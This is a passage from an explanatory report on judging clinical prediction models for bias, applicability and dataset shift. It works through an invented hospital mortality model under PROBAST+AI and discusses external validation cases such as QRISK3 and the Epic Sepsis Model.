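**Missing data.** Many statistical programs drop any patient with a missing value by default. This does little harm if the gaps are random, but in medical records they rarely are, because doctors order tests for patients they are worried about. Delord (2026), in *Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models*, uses the example of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which estimates the risk of kidney failure from age, sex, a blood measure of kidney function, and urine albumin. In British general practice, fewer than a quarter of patients with moderate to severe chronic kidney disease had the urine test within a year. A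 study restricted to tested patients will over-represent the sicker ones.

The restriction can also distort the weights. Doctors order the urine test when the blood measure worsens or when a patient has diabetes or worrying symptoms. Tested patients with good blood results therefore often had another reason for concern. Good kidney function then looks less protective than it is, because in this group it tends to occur alongside other risks. Delord argues this from causal diagrams and does not estimate the size of the distortion.

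The usual remedy for missing values is multiple imputation, which means imputing them several times and combining the results. Zou and colleagues suggest that the best method in an evaluation may be to handle missing values as doctors will in practice, since this gives a realistic estimate of how the model will perform.

**Class-imbalance correction without recalibration.** Discarding patients without the outcome makes the predicted risks too high, as in the admission model. Copying patients with the outcome (random oversampling) has the same effect, as does SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by interpolating between similar real ones.

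Correcting for class imbalance seldom improves a model much. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) re-evaluated a range of published clinical prediction tasks and found that correction often moved calibration intercepts and slopes away from their ideal values, sometimes dramatically, without improving discrimination. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the history of SMOTE, describes a study of 1,566 models from four health databases in which random oversampling and undersampling generally did not raise the AUROC, and both led to overestimated risks.

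PROBAST+AI allows the correction but includes a question on whether the researchers recalibrated the model afterwards. Studies disagree on how well recalibration works. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and gradient boosting, another method that combines many decision trees, on five public datasets. In the most imbalanced dataset, undersampling raised the average gap between predicted and observed risk from under one percentage point to almost 40. A single recalibration step cut the calibration error by up to 66%, with almost no loss in ranking. But in simulations described in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, recalibration could not always repair the damage, and uncorrected models were calibrated at least as well in every scenario. Liu found that SMOTE improved discrimination, but the clinical studies did not, so leaving the data uncorrected is safer for most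 risk models.

**Data leakage** occurs when information from the data used to test a model gets into its development, or the other way round. The simplest case is when the same patient appears in both the development and test data. In fertility research, for example, one woman may have several treatment cycles. If these are split between the two datasets, the model is tested partly on a patient whose data were used to develop it. The British fertility register is anonymized, so researchers who use it can't make sure that each woman's cycles stay in the same dataset.

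Leakage can also happen when the training and test sets share no patients. If researchers use the whole dataset to choose predictors or fill in missing values before splitting it, the test patients' data influence the model. Keeping whichever version scores best on the test patients is also leakage. Shahzad and colleagues found five studies that reused test or validation data to select a model.

A related question in the predictors domain is whether every predictor will be available when doctors use the model. Shahzad and colleagues describe a model that was presented as usable before fertility treatment, but its inputs included the number of embryos transferred. Nobody knows that number before treatment, and it carries information about how well the treatment went. In the same review, models whose papers did not state when doctors should use them had a pooled AUROC of 0.91, compared with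 0.72 for models meant for use before treatment.

**Resampling that skips modelling steps.** Cross-validation and bootstrapping both involve rebuilding the model repeatedly. In cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into, say, ten groups, and for each group they test a model built from the other nine. Both methods correct fully for overfitting only if each rebuild repeats every modelling step, including imputation, choosing predictors and tuning. Suppose researchers pick the best five of sixty predictors using all the patients, then cross-validate only the final model. The patients in each test group have already helped to choose the five predictors, so chance patterns among them raise the score, and cross-validation doesn't correct for the search through sixty predictors, only for fitting the five weights.

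The last evaluation question is whether the researchers measured performance appropriately, for example with calibration, discrimination and net benefit. Zou and colleagues would answer "no" if either calibration or discrimination is missing. Of the 48 fertility studies, 28 reported calibration in some form, but only four gave the calibration slope.

It is debatable whether this omission is bias, because leaving out calibration doesn't make the reported AUROC wrong. Zou and colleagues work through a study of a sepsis model developed on 489,850 patients and tested on 13,581 from another hospital. In the external test, every applicable analysis question gets a "yes" except the one on performance measures, because the paper reports no calibration. That one answer makes the analysis domain high risk, although nothing in the domain suggests the AUROC is inflated. One can defend the rating by arguing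 that an AUROC alone gives too favourable a picture of a model whose probabilities may be far off. Still, a reader who sees only "high risk of bias" can't tell whether the AUROC is inflated or the paper left out a measure.

### One hospital's study, question by question

An invented example shows how the questions work together. A team takes one hospital's electronic records for 3,000 adults who were still in hospital 24 hours after admission, 150 of whom died before discharge. The team wants to predict death using 60 candidate predictors from the first day, such as age, pulse and blood results.

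Because deaths are rare, the team copies the record of each patient who died until it appears 19 times, which gives 2,850 records of deaths and 2,850 of survivors. The team then splits the 5,700 records at random, using 70% to fit a random forest with default settings and 30% to test it. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.97 and no other performance measure. It doesn't justify the sample size or mention missing values.

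The assessor works at the same hospital and is considering the model for its wards. Since the team used the same patients for development and testing, the answers in the first three domains are the same for both parts of the tool:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Appropriate data sources? | Yes | The paper names the hospital and its record system |
| 1.2 Appropriate study design? | Probably no | The hospital kept the records for patient care, not for research |
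| 1.3 Representative patients? | Yes | The team included every adult still in hospital after 24 hours |
| 2.1 Same definition and measurement of predictors for everyone? | Probably yes | All wards follow the same procedures |
| 2.2 Same preparation of predictors for everyone? | Yes | One program processed all the records |
| 2.3 Predictors measured without knowledge of the outcome? | Yes | Staff recorded them on the first day |
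| 2.4 Predictors available when doctors will use the model? | Yes | All are on file after 24 hours |
| 3.1 Appropriate outcome? | Yes | Death requires no subjective judgement |
| 3.2 Same outcome definition for everyone? | Yes | The hospital records every death in the same way |
| 3.3 Outcome assessed without using the predictors? | Yes | Pulse and blood results do not affect whether staff record a death |
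| 3.4 Appropriate interval between predictors and outcome? | Probably yes | The model is meant to cover the rest of the hospital stay |

The predictors and outcome domains are rated low for both quality concern and risk of bias. The rating for the participants domain depends on how strictly the assessor treats an answer of "probably no" on study design, which Zou and colleagues usually give when the data are routine records. Under their rule, this answer makes the domain high risk. An assessor using the discretion that Moons and colleagues allow could still rate it low, since hospitals record deaths and first-day measurements fairly reliably. This report uses the low rating.

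The problems are in the analysis:

| Part and question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Development 4.1 Reasonable sample size? | No | There are 2.5 deaths per candidate predictor, and the paper gives no justification |
| Development 4.2 Appropriate handling of predictors? | Yes | The forest uses the measured values without imposing cut-offs in advance |
| Development 4.3 Appropriate handling of missing data? | Probably no | The paper does not mention missing values |
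| Development 4.4 Recalibration after imbalance correction? | No | The team did not recalibrate |
| Development 4.5 Methods against overfitting? | No | The team used default settings on a small sample |
| Evaluation 4.1 More than apparent performance? | Probably no | The test records include copies of development patients |
| Evaluation 4.2 Reasonable sample size? | No | The test records contain practically no deaths that are new to the model |
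| Evaluation 4.3 Appropriate handling of missing data? | Probably no | The paper does not mention missing values |
| Evaluation 4.4 Tested on data without imbalance correction? | No | Half of the test records are deaths, against 5% of real patients |
| Evaluation 4.5 Leakage avoided? | No | The team copied records before splitting them |
| Evaluation 4.6 All modelling steps repeated in resampling? | Not applicable | The team used one split, not bootstrapping or cross-validation |
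| Evaluation 4.7 Appropriate performance measures? | No | The paper reports only the AUROC |

Zou and colleagues recommend answering the question on missing data with "no" or "probably no", rather than "no information", when a paper does not report whether it excluded incomplete records, because most modelling software excludes them automatically.

The copying is the most serious flaw. About 855 of the 1,710 test records are deaths. A patient who died would be new to the model only if all 19 copies of their record landed in the test set, and the chance of that is 0.3 to the power of 19, or about one in ten billion. A random forest can memorize individual patients, so it gives high risks to the deaths that were also in its training data. The 0.97 is therefore close to apparent performance, although the paper presents it as a test on separate data.

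The copying also spoils the probabilities. It multiplies the odds of death in the data by 19:

> odds in the balanced data = 19 × true odds

Even without overfitting, the model would predict a risk of 50% for a patient whose true risk is 5%, and 16% for one whose true risk is 1%. A calibration plot of the test records would not show this error, because the team inflated the death rate in those records too. PROBAST+AI therefore includes questions about recalibration in its development part and about uncorrected test data in its evaluation part.

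The ratings follow:

| Domain | Concern about development quality | Risk of bias in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | Low | Low |
| Predictors | Low | Low |
| Outcome | Low | Low |
| Analysis | High | High |
| Overall | High | High |

The exception for large datasets does not apply, because 150 deaths are few for 60 predictors and the internal validation has data leakage. A stricter rating of the participants domain would not change the overall result. PROBAST does not estimate the error in the AUROC of 0.97, but the leakage would bias that figure upwards.

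The team could correct much of the evaluation without collecting data on new patients. It could drop the copying, explain any missing values and handle them properly, and repeat every modelling step in each bootstrap sample. It could then report calibration and net benefit alongside the AUROC. The new AUROC would probably be much lower but more trustworthy. Improving the model itself is harder, because 150 deaths are too few for a flexible model with 60 predictors. The team would need to find more patients or cut predictors on medical grounds, without looking at the outcomes.

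## Applicability: whether a model fits the intended use

An assessor judges applicability by comparing a study's participants and setting, its predictors and its outcome with those of the intended use, and rates the concern about each as low, high or unclear. In 2019, *PROBAST* defined applicability only in relation to a systematic review's question. Moons and colleagues later added the assessor's intended use of the model, so a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model can now make the same judgement as a reviewer.

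An applicability rating compares a study with the assessor's own question, so two people with different questions can rate the same study differently and both be right. The first step in PROBAST is therefore to write down that question.

### Stating the question: PICOTS

The usual format is PICOTS, which stands for population, index model (the model under assessment), comparator (any rival model), outcome, timing and setting. Timing covers both when the doctor predicts and how far ahead. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies* (2014), which introduced the CHARMS checklist, has a similar list of seven issues that includes the intended moment of use.

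The model in the invented hospital study uses first-day measurements to predict death before discharge in adults still in hospital after 24 hours. A consultant on the same hospital's wards wants to know which patients to watch more closely. An emergency doctor in another town wants to decide, as patients arrive, who should go to intensive care.

| | Ward consultant | Emergency doctor |
|---|---|---|
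| Population | Adults in hospital for at least 24 hours | All seriously ill adults who arrive |
| Index model | The random forest | The random forest |
| Comparator | None | The score that nurses already use |
| Outcome | Death before discharge | Death within 48 hours |
| Timing of the prediction | 24 hours after admission | On arrival |
| Setting | The hospital that supplied the data | An emergency department elsewhere |
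| Concern about participants | Low | High |
| Concern about predictors | Low | High |
| Concern about outcome | Low | High |

As with risk of bias, one high concern is enough to make the overall rating high. The consultant and the emergency doctor should still agree that the AUROC of 0.97 is inflated, since that flaw doesn't depend on how either of them intends to use the model.

### The three judgements

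Participants often don't match the intended use when researchers collect their data in a specialist clinic but general practitioners want to use the model. *PROBAST* points out that hospital patients typically have more severe disease. Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients have the disease, but only 3% of the people who see a GP with the same complaint. Even if the predictors distinguish people with and without the disease equally well in both places, someone with a predicted risk of 40% from the clinic's model would have a risk of only about 5% in general practice. The model may also rank patients less well there, because GPs see the disease earlier, when its signs are less pronounced.

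Patients can differ even when the setting is the same. In *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017) built the model from the records of 7.89 million patients in English general practices. All were aged 25 to 84, and none had cardiovascular disease or a statin prescription at the start. *Determining cardiovascular risk in patients with unattributed chest pain* (2023) tested QRISK3 on 374,917 British primary care patients who had chest pain without a recorded cause. The model discriminated reasonably well, with a c-statistic of 0.79, but the predicted risk was only about half the observed risk. That result matters much more to a GP treating someone with chest pain than to one screening people without symptoms.

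The assessor considers the definition, preparation, measurement and timing of the predictors. The emergency doctor can't use a blood result that arrives an hour after the decision, however well it predicts death. A signalling question also covers whether predictors are available in time, but it concerns the moment at which the developers intended the model to be used. In the invented study, the answer to that question is therefore "yes", even though the emergency doctor has a high concern about applicability. de Jong, Ramspek and colleagues (2021), in *Appraising prediction research*, describe two other mismatches. A model that needs laboratory values suits general practice poorly if GPs don't routinely take blood, and a predictor that the developers measured with specialized equipment will probably perform worse when a hospital measures it by routine methods.

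A model's outcome can differ from the one the assessor needs because the researchers used a stand-in. Suppose a model predicts whether a hospital will enter a billing code for a disease, but the assessor wants the probability of the disease itself. If the hospital enters the code for 60% of patients with the disease and 1% of those without it, regardless of their predicted risk, a patient with a 10% chance of getting the code has a 15% chance of having the disease. The same outcome would raise no concern for a finance department that wants to forecast bills.

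Composite outcomes, which count any of several events, can cause a subtler mismatch. De Jong and colleagues found that some models for ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a clot, also counted strokes caused by bleeding. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a blood thinner needs separate estimates of these two risks, because the drug lowers the first and raises the second.

The analysis domain has no applicability rating. *PROBAST* gives no explicit reason, but its definition of applicability suggests that participants, predictors and outcomes can suit one user and not another, whereas leakage or overfitting is a fault for everybody. De Jong and colleagues would make an exception for calibration. They suggest rating concern about clinical applicability as high whenever a paper gives incomplete information on calibration, because doctors who base treatment on a predicted risk need that risk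 to be accurate. Their suggestion has some merit, because the importance of calibration depends on the use. A clinic that only wants to phone its fifty highest-risk patients, for example, can manage with a good ranking. PROBAST+AI instead treats incomplete calibration reporting as a risk-of-bias problem whatever the intended use.

### Bias, applicability and generalizability

Applicability is about whether the patients a study set out to represent are the ones the assessor is interested in, whereas risk of bias is about whether the study's results are correct for those patients. Moons and colleagues give the example of a model whose data suited its developers' purpose but not the assessor's, so concern about quality is low and concern about applicability is high.

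Risk of bias and applicability are easy to confuse in practice. One signalling question on bias is whether the dataset is representative, but the population it should represent is not specified. Assessors who compare the dataset with their own patients will mark the same mismatch down twice, as bias and as poor applicability. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, cite a review of COVID-19 models that rated 35 external validations at high risk of bias for their participants or data. They attribute this to inappropriate datasets and discuss it as an example of researchers using whatever data were convenient. It seems clearer to judge representativeness against the population the study names, and to consider the assessor's own population only when rating applicability.

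Generalizability is how well a model performs across many populations and settings, and researchers need several datasets to measure it. But an assessor can judge applicability from the methods section of a single paper. A model that works only in the hospital that built it generalizes badly, but may still suit that hospital. A high concern about applicability means that the study is weak evidence about the assessor's patients, not that the model will fail.

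UK Biobank, a large British research cohort that many teams use to test models, shows how these notions differ. Riley and colleagues warn that it is highly selective and includes only people aged 40 to 69, which leaves a model's performance in younger and older adults uncertain. QRISK3, meant for ages 25 to 84, had a c-statistic of 0.862 in women and 0.848 in men in English general practice, according to *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (2024). Its best c-statistics in UK Biobank were only 0.75 in women and 0.69 in men, according to *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* (2026).

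Some of that drop is what one would expect from the age limits alone. Age is a strong predictor, and a cohort without 30-year-olds or 80-year-olds lacks the pairs of patients that are easiest to put in order. Suppose a model uses only age and its risks are exactly right, the outcome is rare, and the patients are spread evenly over the age range. Then:

> c = 1/(1 − exp(−k)) − 1/k

Here k is the weight on age multiplied by the width of the age range in years. With the weight of 0.05 from the small admission model, c falls from 0.72 for ages 25 to 84 to 0.62 for ages 40 to 69, although nothing is wrong with the model.

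There are other differences besides the age limits. *External validation of the accuracy of cardiovascular risk prediction tools* (2025) describes UK Biobank as less representative of the general population, and found that QRISK3 often predicted too much risk there. Outcome definitions matter too. The 2026 comparison also tested the American PREVENT model and SCORE2, and each of the three models defines cardiovascular disease differently. Changing the definition had little effect on how well the models ranked people, but PREVENT looked better calibrated against QRISK3's outcome.

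An evaluation in UK Biobank can therefore have a low risk of bias as an estimate for people like its participants. An assessor who wants a model for all adults should still rate concern about participants as high, whatever the c-statistic, because the cohort includes nobody aged 30 or 80. The age limits don't matter to someone planning a screening programme for people in their fifties, but they would still need to consider whether people who join a research cohort resemble those who would come for screening.

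### The case for targeted validation

Sperrin and colleagues argue that researchers should consider applicability when they design a validation study, rather than leaving readers to check it afterwards. Researchers should first name the population and setting where doctors might use the model, and then find data that match. The team calls this targeted validation, and argues that no validation study should take place until somebody has identified such a use.

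Sperrin and colleagues give the example of T-MACS, a model that estimates the probability of a heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built it with data from one Manchester hospital and tested it in others nearby, which is good evidence for using it in Manchester. A London hospital would need a new test of the same model. For use across the whole country, researchers would need data from many British hospitals and an estimate of how much performance varies between them. Another team tested T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand. Sperrin and colleagues consider that study very valuable for anyone considering the model there, but little evidence for a British hospital.

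A model's performance varies between hospitals because they differ in patient mix, in how common the outcome is, and in how strongly the predictors relate to it. Sperrin and colleagues therefore want researchers to describe a model as "validated for" a particular population, never just "validated".

Sperrin and colleagues conclude that some models need no external validation. If the development data are plentiful and already come from the intended population, a thorough internal validation estimates how the model will perform there, and testing it in a distant hospital adds little. PROBAST makes a similar exception for large datasets, but Sperrin and colleagues also require the data to match the intended use, however large the dataset.

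Often no data exist for the intended hospital. Sperrin and colleagues call the difference between the patients a model was tested on and the patients it is intended for a validation gap, and recommend describing it and, where possible, correcting for it by reweighting. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 10% risk for patients under 80, but predicts 30% for older patients when 45% have the outcome. The O:E ratio is 1.21 in a hospital where 20% of patients are 80 or over, and would be 1.41 in one where 60% are. The second hospital can calculate this from the first one's results without following up its own patients, provided that patients of the same age have the same risks in both places. That assumption is hard to check without outcome data from the second hospital.

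*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) argues that neither good internal validation nor one favourable external validation can show that a model works in its intended setting. Patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time, so even a perfectly targeted test goes out of date. Sperrin and colleagues concede much of this, writing that there is always a gap in time between the test and when hospitals start using the model.

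Distant tests may also be more informative than the T-MACS example implies. Riley and colleagues argue that the more populations and settings a model does well in, the more likely it is to be useful in untested ones. *Targeted validation*, which shares three authors with that paper, accepts a version of this point: if performance varies little among the British hospitals tested, other British hospitals can have some confidence in the model. One Australian study is weak evidence for a hospital in London, but consistent results from thirty varied hospitals would be good evidence, arguably better than a small local test with a wide confidence interval. It seems sensible for a hospital about to adopt a model to rely first on local data if it has enough, and otherwise on the spread of results elsewhere.

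### How reviewers use the rating

Early users of PROBAST often skipped applicability. De Jong and colleagues found 50 systematic reviews that had used the tool within about a year of its publication. All 50 reported on risk of bias, but 17 gave no information on applicability.

Reviewers who do rate applicability tend to have little concern about it. Four reviews from 2026 are typical, though too few to give a reliable average: *Risk prediction models for oral frailty in older adults*, *Risk prediction model for thrombosis in leukemia patients*, *Risk prediction models for malnutrition in patients with cancer* and *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*.

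| Subject of the review | Studies | High risk of bias | Low concern about applicability | Unclear | High concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral frailty | 17 | 17 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Thrombosis in leukaemia | 14 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Malnutrition in cancer | 16 | 16 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| AI electrocardiography | 13 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Overall, 43 of the 60 studies raised low concern and nine raised high concern. Participants were the usual source of concern in the three reviews that rated each domain or named the cause. All seven high ratings in the leukaemia and malnutrition reviews involved them. The electrocardiography review gives a single applicability rating per study, so readers can't tell whether the patients, the predictors or the outcome caused the concern.

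Low ratings of concern about applicability depend partly on how reviewers frame their questions. If a review includes only studies that match its question exactly, then by *PROBAST*'s logic none of them can raise a concern. A very broad question has much the same effect. *Prediction models for early neurological deterioration in patients with acute ischemic stroke* (2026) lists the setting in its PICOTS table as "No limitation, inpatients or outpatients", so no study could fail to match on setting. A doctor on a stroke ward has a much narrower question and would have to write a new PICOTS statement and rate the studies again.

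## Dataset shift: how a sound model comes to predict badly

A prediction model can be well built, tested without bias and matched to its intended use, and still predict badly in another hospital or a few years later. The most likely cause is dataset shift, a difference in the joint distribution P(X, Y) between the development data and the patients the model is used on. P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of predictor values X and outcome Y occurs. Chance differences between samples from the same population don't count as dataset shift.

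### What can change

The joint distribution has two parts:

> P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) describes the mix of patients. P(Y | X), which a model estimates, is the risk for patients with given predictor values. Either can change without the other. The overall frequency of the outcome, P(Y), is the average risk across all patients, so it can change because the patients are different or because similar patients have different risks. Changes in measurement, such as a new scanner or new diagnostic codes, may also shift the recorded values of X or Y even though the patients are the same.

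Machine-learning researchers and epidemiologists use different words for these changes, which *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) tries to match up:

| What changes | Machine-learning term | Epidemiological term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X) | Covariate shift | Different case mix | Doctors use a model built in adults to assess children |
| P(Y) | Prior probability shift | Different prevalence or incidence | GPs use a model built in hospital patients |
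| P(Y given X) | Concept shift | Different risk for similar patients | Vaccination lowers the risk that goes with given COVID-19 symptoms |
| How staff measure X or Y | Domain shift | Measurement error or bias | A hospital uses another manufacturer's scanner |

Epidemiologists call a model transportable if it keeps its performance in a different but related population. When a model is not fully transportable, dataset shift produces heterogeneity, which is real variation in performance between places or periods.

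Many machine-learning authors use the term "covariate shift" only when P(Y | X) stays the same. The 2022 framework drops this condition because several changes often occur together, and gives an example from sleep medicine. Even if researchers pick people from the general population who match a sleep clinic's patients on every measured characteristic, a model will perform differently in the two groups, because some of the reasons doctors refer patients are unmeasured. Similarly, QRISK3 underestimates risk in people with unexplained chest pain, a symptom it does not include as a predictor.

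### Three hospitals, one model

Suppose a model has a single predictor, a marker in the blood. It predicts a risk of 30% for patients with the marker and 10% for patients without it. At hospital A, where researchers developed the model, half of the patients have the marker and both predictions are right. At hospital B, 80% have the marker and the true risks are still 30% and 10%. At hospital C, half have the marker, as at A, but the true risks are only 15% and 5%. For 1,000 patients at each hospital, the results are:

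| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the marker | 500 | 800 | 500 |
| Outcomes among patients with the marker | 150 | 240 | 75 |
| Outcomes among patients without it | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| Total outcomes observed | 200 | 260 | 100 |
| Total outcomes predicted | 200 | 260 | 200 |
| O:E ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| c-statistic | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Many pairs of patients have the same predicted risk here, and the c-statistic counts each tie as half a correct pair. For a model with one yes-or-no predictor, it simplifies to:

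> c = 0.5 + (s − f)/2

Here s is the share of patients with the outcome who have the marker, and f is the same share among patients without the outcome. At A, s is 75% and f is 44%; at B, they are 92% and 76%. Because most patients at B get the same prediction, 72% of the pairs are ties, compared with 47% at A. This lowers the c-statistic to 0.58, even though every prediction is right. At C, s is 75% and f is 47%, so the c-statistic is almost as high as at A, but the predictions are twice as high as they should be.

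Someone who monitored only the c-statistic would worry about B and see little wrong at C, but the problem at C is the one that matters for patients. Suppose doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, which means everyone with the marker. At B, the model's net benefit is 0.10, compared with 0.075 for treating everybody. At C, it is −0.03, which is worse than treating nobody. Discrimination alone therefore can't diagnose shift. Calibration reveals the problem at C, but detecting the change at B requires comparing the patients themselves.

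Subtracting 0.85 from the log-odds of every prediction nearly corrects the model at C. Predictions of 30% and 10% become 15.5% and 4.5%, and the true risks are 15% and 5%. The c-statistic stays at 0.64.

A change in measurement has a different effect. Suppose hospital A switches to a cheaper test that misses a third of the patients with the marker, at random. The risk among patients who test positive is still 30%, but those who test negative now include some who have the marker, so the risk in this group rises from 10% to 15%. Although the patients' health hasn't changed, the model's prediction for this group is now too low.

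### Prognosis and diagnosis

In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) argues that a new case mix may disrupt either discrimination or calibration, depending on whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes them. Calibration depends on P(Y | X), the distribution of the outcome given the predictors, whereas discrimination depends on P(X | Y), the distribution of the predictors given the outcome. In prognosis, the predictors are often causes, as when age and cholesterol contribute to a later heart attack. In diagnosis, they are often effects, as when a heart attack causes chest pain and an abnormal electrocardiogram. The paper defines a shift in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same.

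For a prognostic model, this means a change in P(X), as at hospital B. A perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated if the new patients' predictor values also occurred in the development data, but its c-statistic changes.

For a diagnostic model, prevalence shift means a change in P(Y), the proportion of patients who have the disease. Suppose the marker is a sign of a disease that 20% of patients have at hospital A, but only 10% have at another hospital. If the marker is as common at the second hospital as at A, both among people with the disease and among people without it, the c-statistic stays at 0.66. But the risks fall to 16% with the marker and 4.7% without it, so the old predictions are too high. A new intercept would correct them exactly. The risks at hospital C are close to these, which is why a new intercept works so well there.

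To test the theory, van Amsterdam used a registry of cardiovascular models covering 1,170 external validations of 342 models. The change in discrimination between development and validation had about eight times the variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). That fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models. The registry had no figures on calibration, so the half of the theory that concerns calibration remains untested.

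Many diagnostic models include causes of the disease, such as age, as predictors. A pure change in prevalence would leave sensitivity and specificity the same, but reviews of diagnostic models find that both vary with prevalence. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a model for deep vein thrombosis, built in hospital patients, that had lower sensitivity and specificity in primary care.

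The theory implies that if a model's discrimination and calibration both stay the same in a validation study at a new hospital, the patients there were probably much like the original ones. A change in one but not the other is better evidence that the model is robust.

### Cardiovascular models in new patients

The registry belongs to Tufts Medical Center in Boston, where researchers have also tested many of its models. In *Clinical Prediction Models for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, Gulati, Brazil and colleagues (2021) applied each of 63 models for people at risk of cardiovascular disease to participants in up to four large clinical trials, which gave 88 model-trial pairs. For 54 pairs, the model's original paper had reported a c-statistic. The median was 0.77 in the development data and 0.63 in the trials.

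To find out how much of this loss came from case mix, the team calculated the c-statistic each model would have had in the trial participants if its predicted risks had been correct. At hospital B, this figure would be 0.58, the same as the observed c-statistic, so case mix explains the whole fall. At hospital C, it would be 0.66, as at A, so the fall to 0.64 comes from incorrect predicted risks. In the trials, about half the loss came from a narrower case mix and half from the models themselves.

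Clinical experts, who did not know the models' original c-statistics, also judged how similar each trial's participants were to the development patients. Models did better in similar groups, with a median c-statistic of 0.67 and a calibration slope of 0.69, compared with 0.60 and 0.58 in less similar ones. Overfitting could also have lowered these slopes, and the study can't separate its effect from that of shift. The results may not be typical, because trial participants are a selected group and the team could test only 63 of 195 candidate models. It could not test the others because the trials had not recorded some predictors and some papers gave too little detail.

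The errors were large enough to affect treatment. With a treatment threshold at half the average risk, 41 of the 62 pairs that the team could assess did worse than treating everyone. With a threshold at twice the average risk, 31 did worse than treating no one. With a threshold equal to the average risk, only five did worse than the better of those two policies.

Differences between hospitals can mislead researchers even within a model's development data. Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, examined walking data from 133 people, 65 of whom had Parkinson's disease. One site had supplied 49 patients and no healthy controls, another had supplied 49 controls and no patients, and only the third had supplied both. A model that used 159 measurements of walking had an AUROC of 0.88 in cross-validation, with no person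 in both the training and test data, but a model given only the site reached 0.96.

The walking model's AUROC was 0.67 within the mixed site, and it fell to 0.58 when the team trained the model on the other two sites and tested it on the mixed site. Both estimates are imprecise because the mixed site had only 35 people, and both confidence intervals include 0.5. Walking may still carry information about Parkinson's disease, but cross-validation could not separate that information from differences between the sites, because the link between site and diagnosis was the same in every training and test set.

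### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known example of a model that performed worse than expected in new hospitals is the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model identified only a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

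Much of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined the outcome differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

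The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for the model's poor results. A patient on antibiotics usually has a doctor who suspects an infection, so a model that gives such patients high scores partly repeats the doctor's judgement. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 is therefore poor evidence of how much patients differ between hospitals. Epic would probably have seen some of that fall in its own development hospitals if it had used the stricter test.

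A 2023 study of nine hospitals in one network is more informative on that point, because the same researchers analysed all nine. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72, based on figures the researchers supplied. The AUROC was lowest, at 0.54 and 0.56, in the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis. The model also did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

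Patel and colleagues calculate an average AUROC of 0.65 across 11 sites from three studies, and estimate that almost all of the variation between sites was not due to chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that published external results range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, though more than 100 organizations still used the first.

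The new version is clearly better, but the same alert threshold still performs differently across health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the threshold at 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, and another at 37. If the first had used 37, it would have missed many more cases. The model did best where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay is harder to predict.

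Laboratory routines also mattered. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour of care, until a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. This exclusion removed 10% of sepsis cases at one system and 30% at another. Every site had tuned the model, so the study can't show how it performs in a hospital that installs it without tuning.

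### Drift over the years

Patients, treatments and record systems also change within a single hospital. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, found 15 studies of clinical models whose data had shifted over time. All 11 studies that checked calibration found that it had worsened, but only three of the 12 that checked discrimination found a decline. Eight studies linked the shift to changes in the outcome rate, three to changes in case mix, two to changes in the relationship between predictors and outcome, and two to a new record system.

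These numbers are probably too high for models in general, because the review included only studies that had tried to correct for shift, and researchers have little reason to correct a model that still works. The contrast between calibration and discrimination is more informative. The same contrast appears at hospital C, where everyone's risk has fallen by about the same proportion, as it might when care improves, and the ranking of patients has hardly changed.

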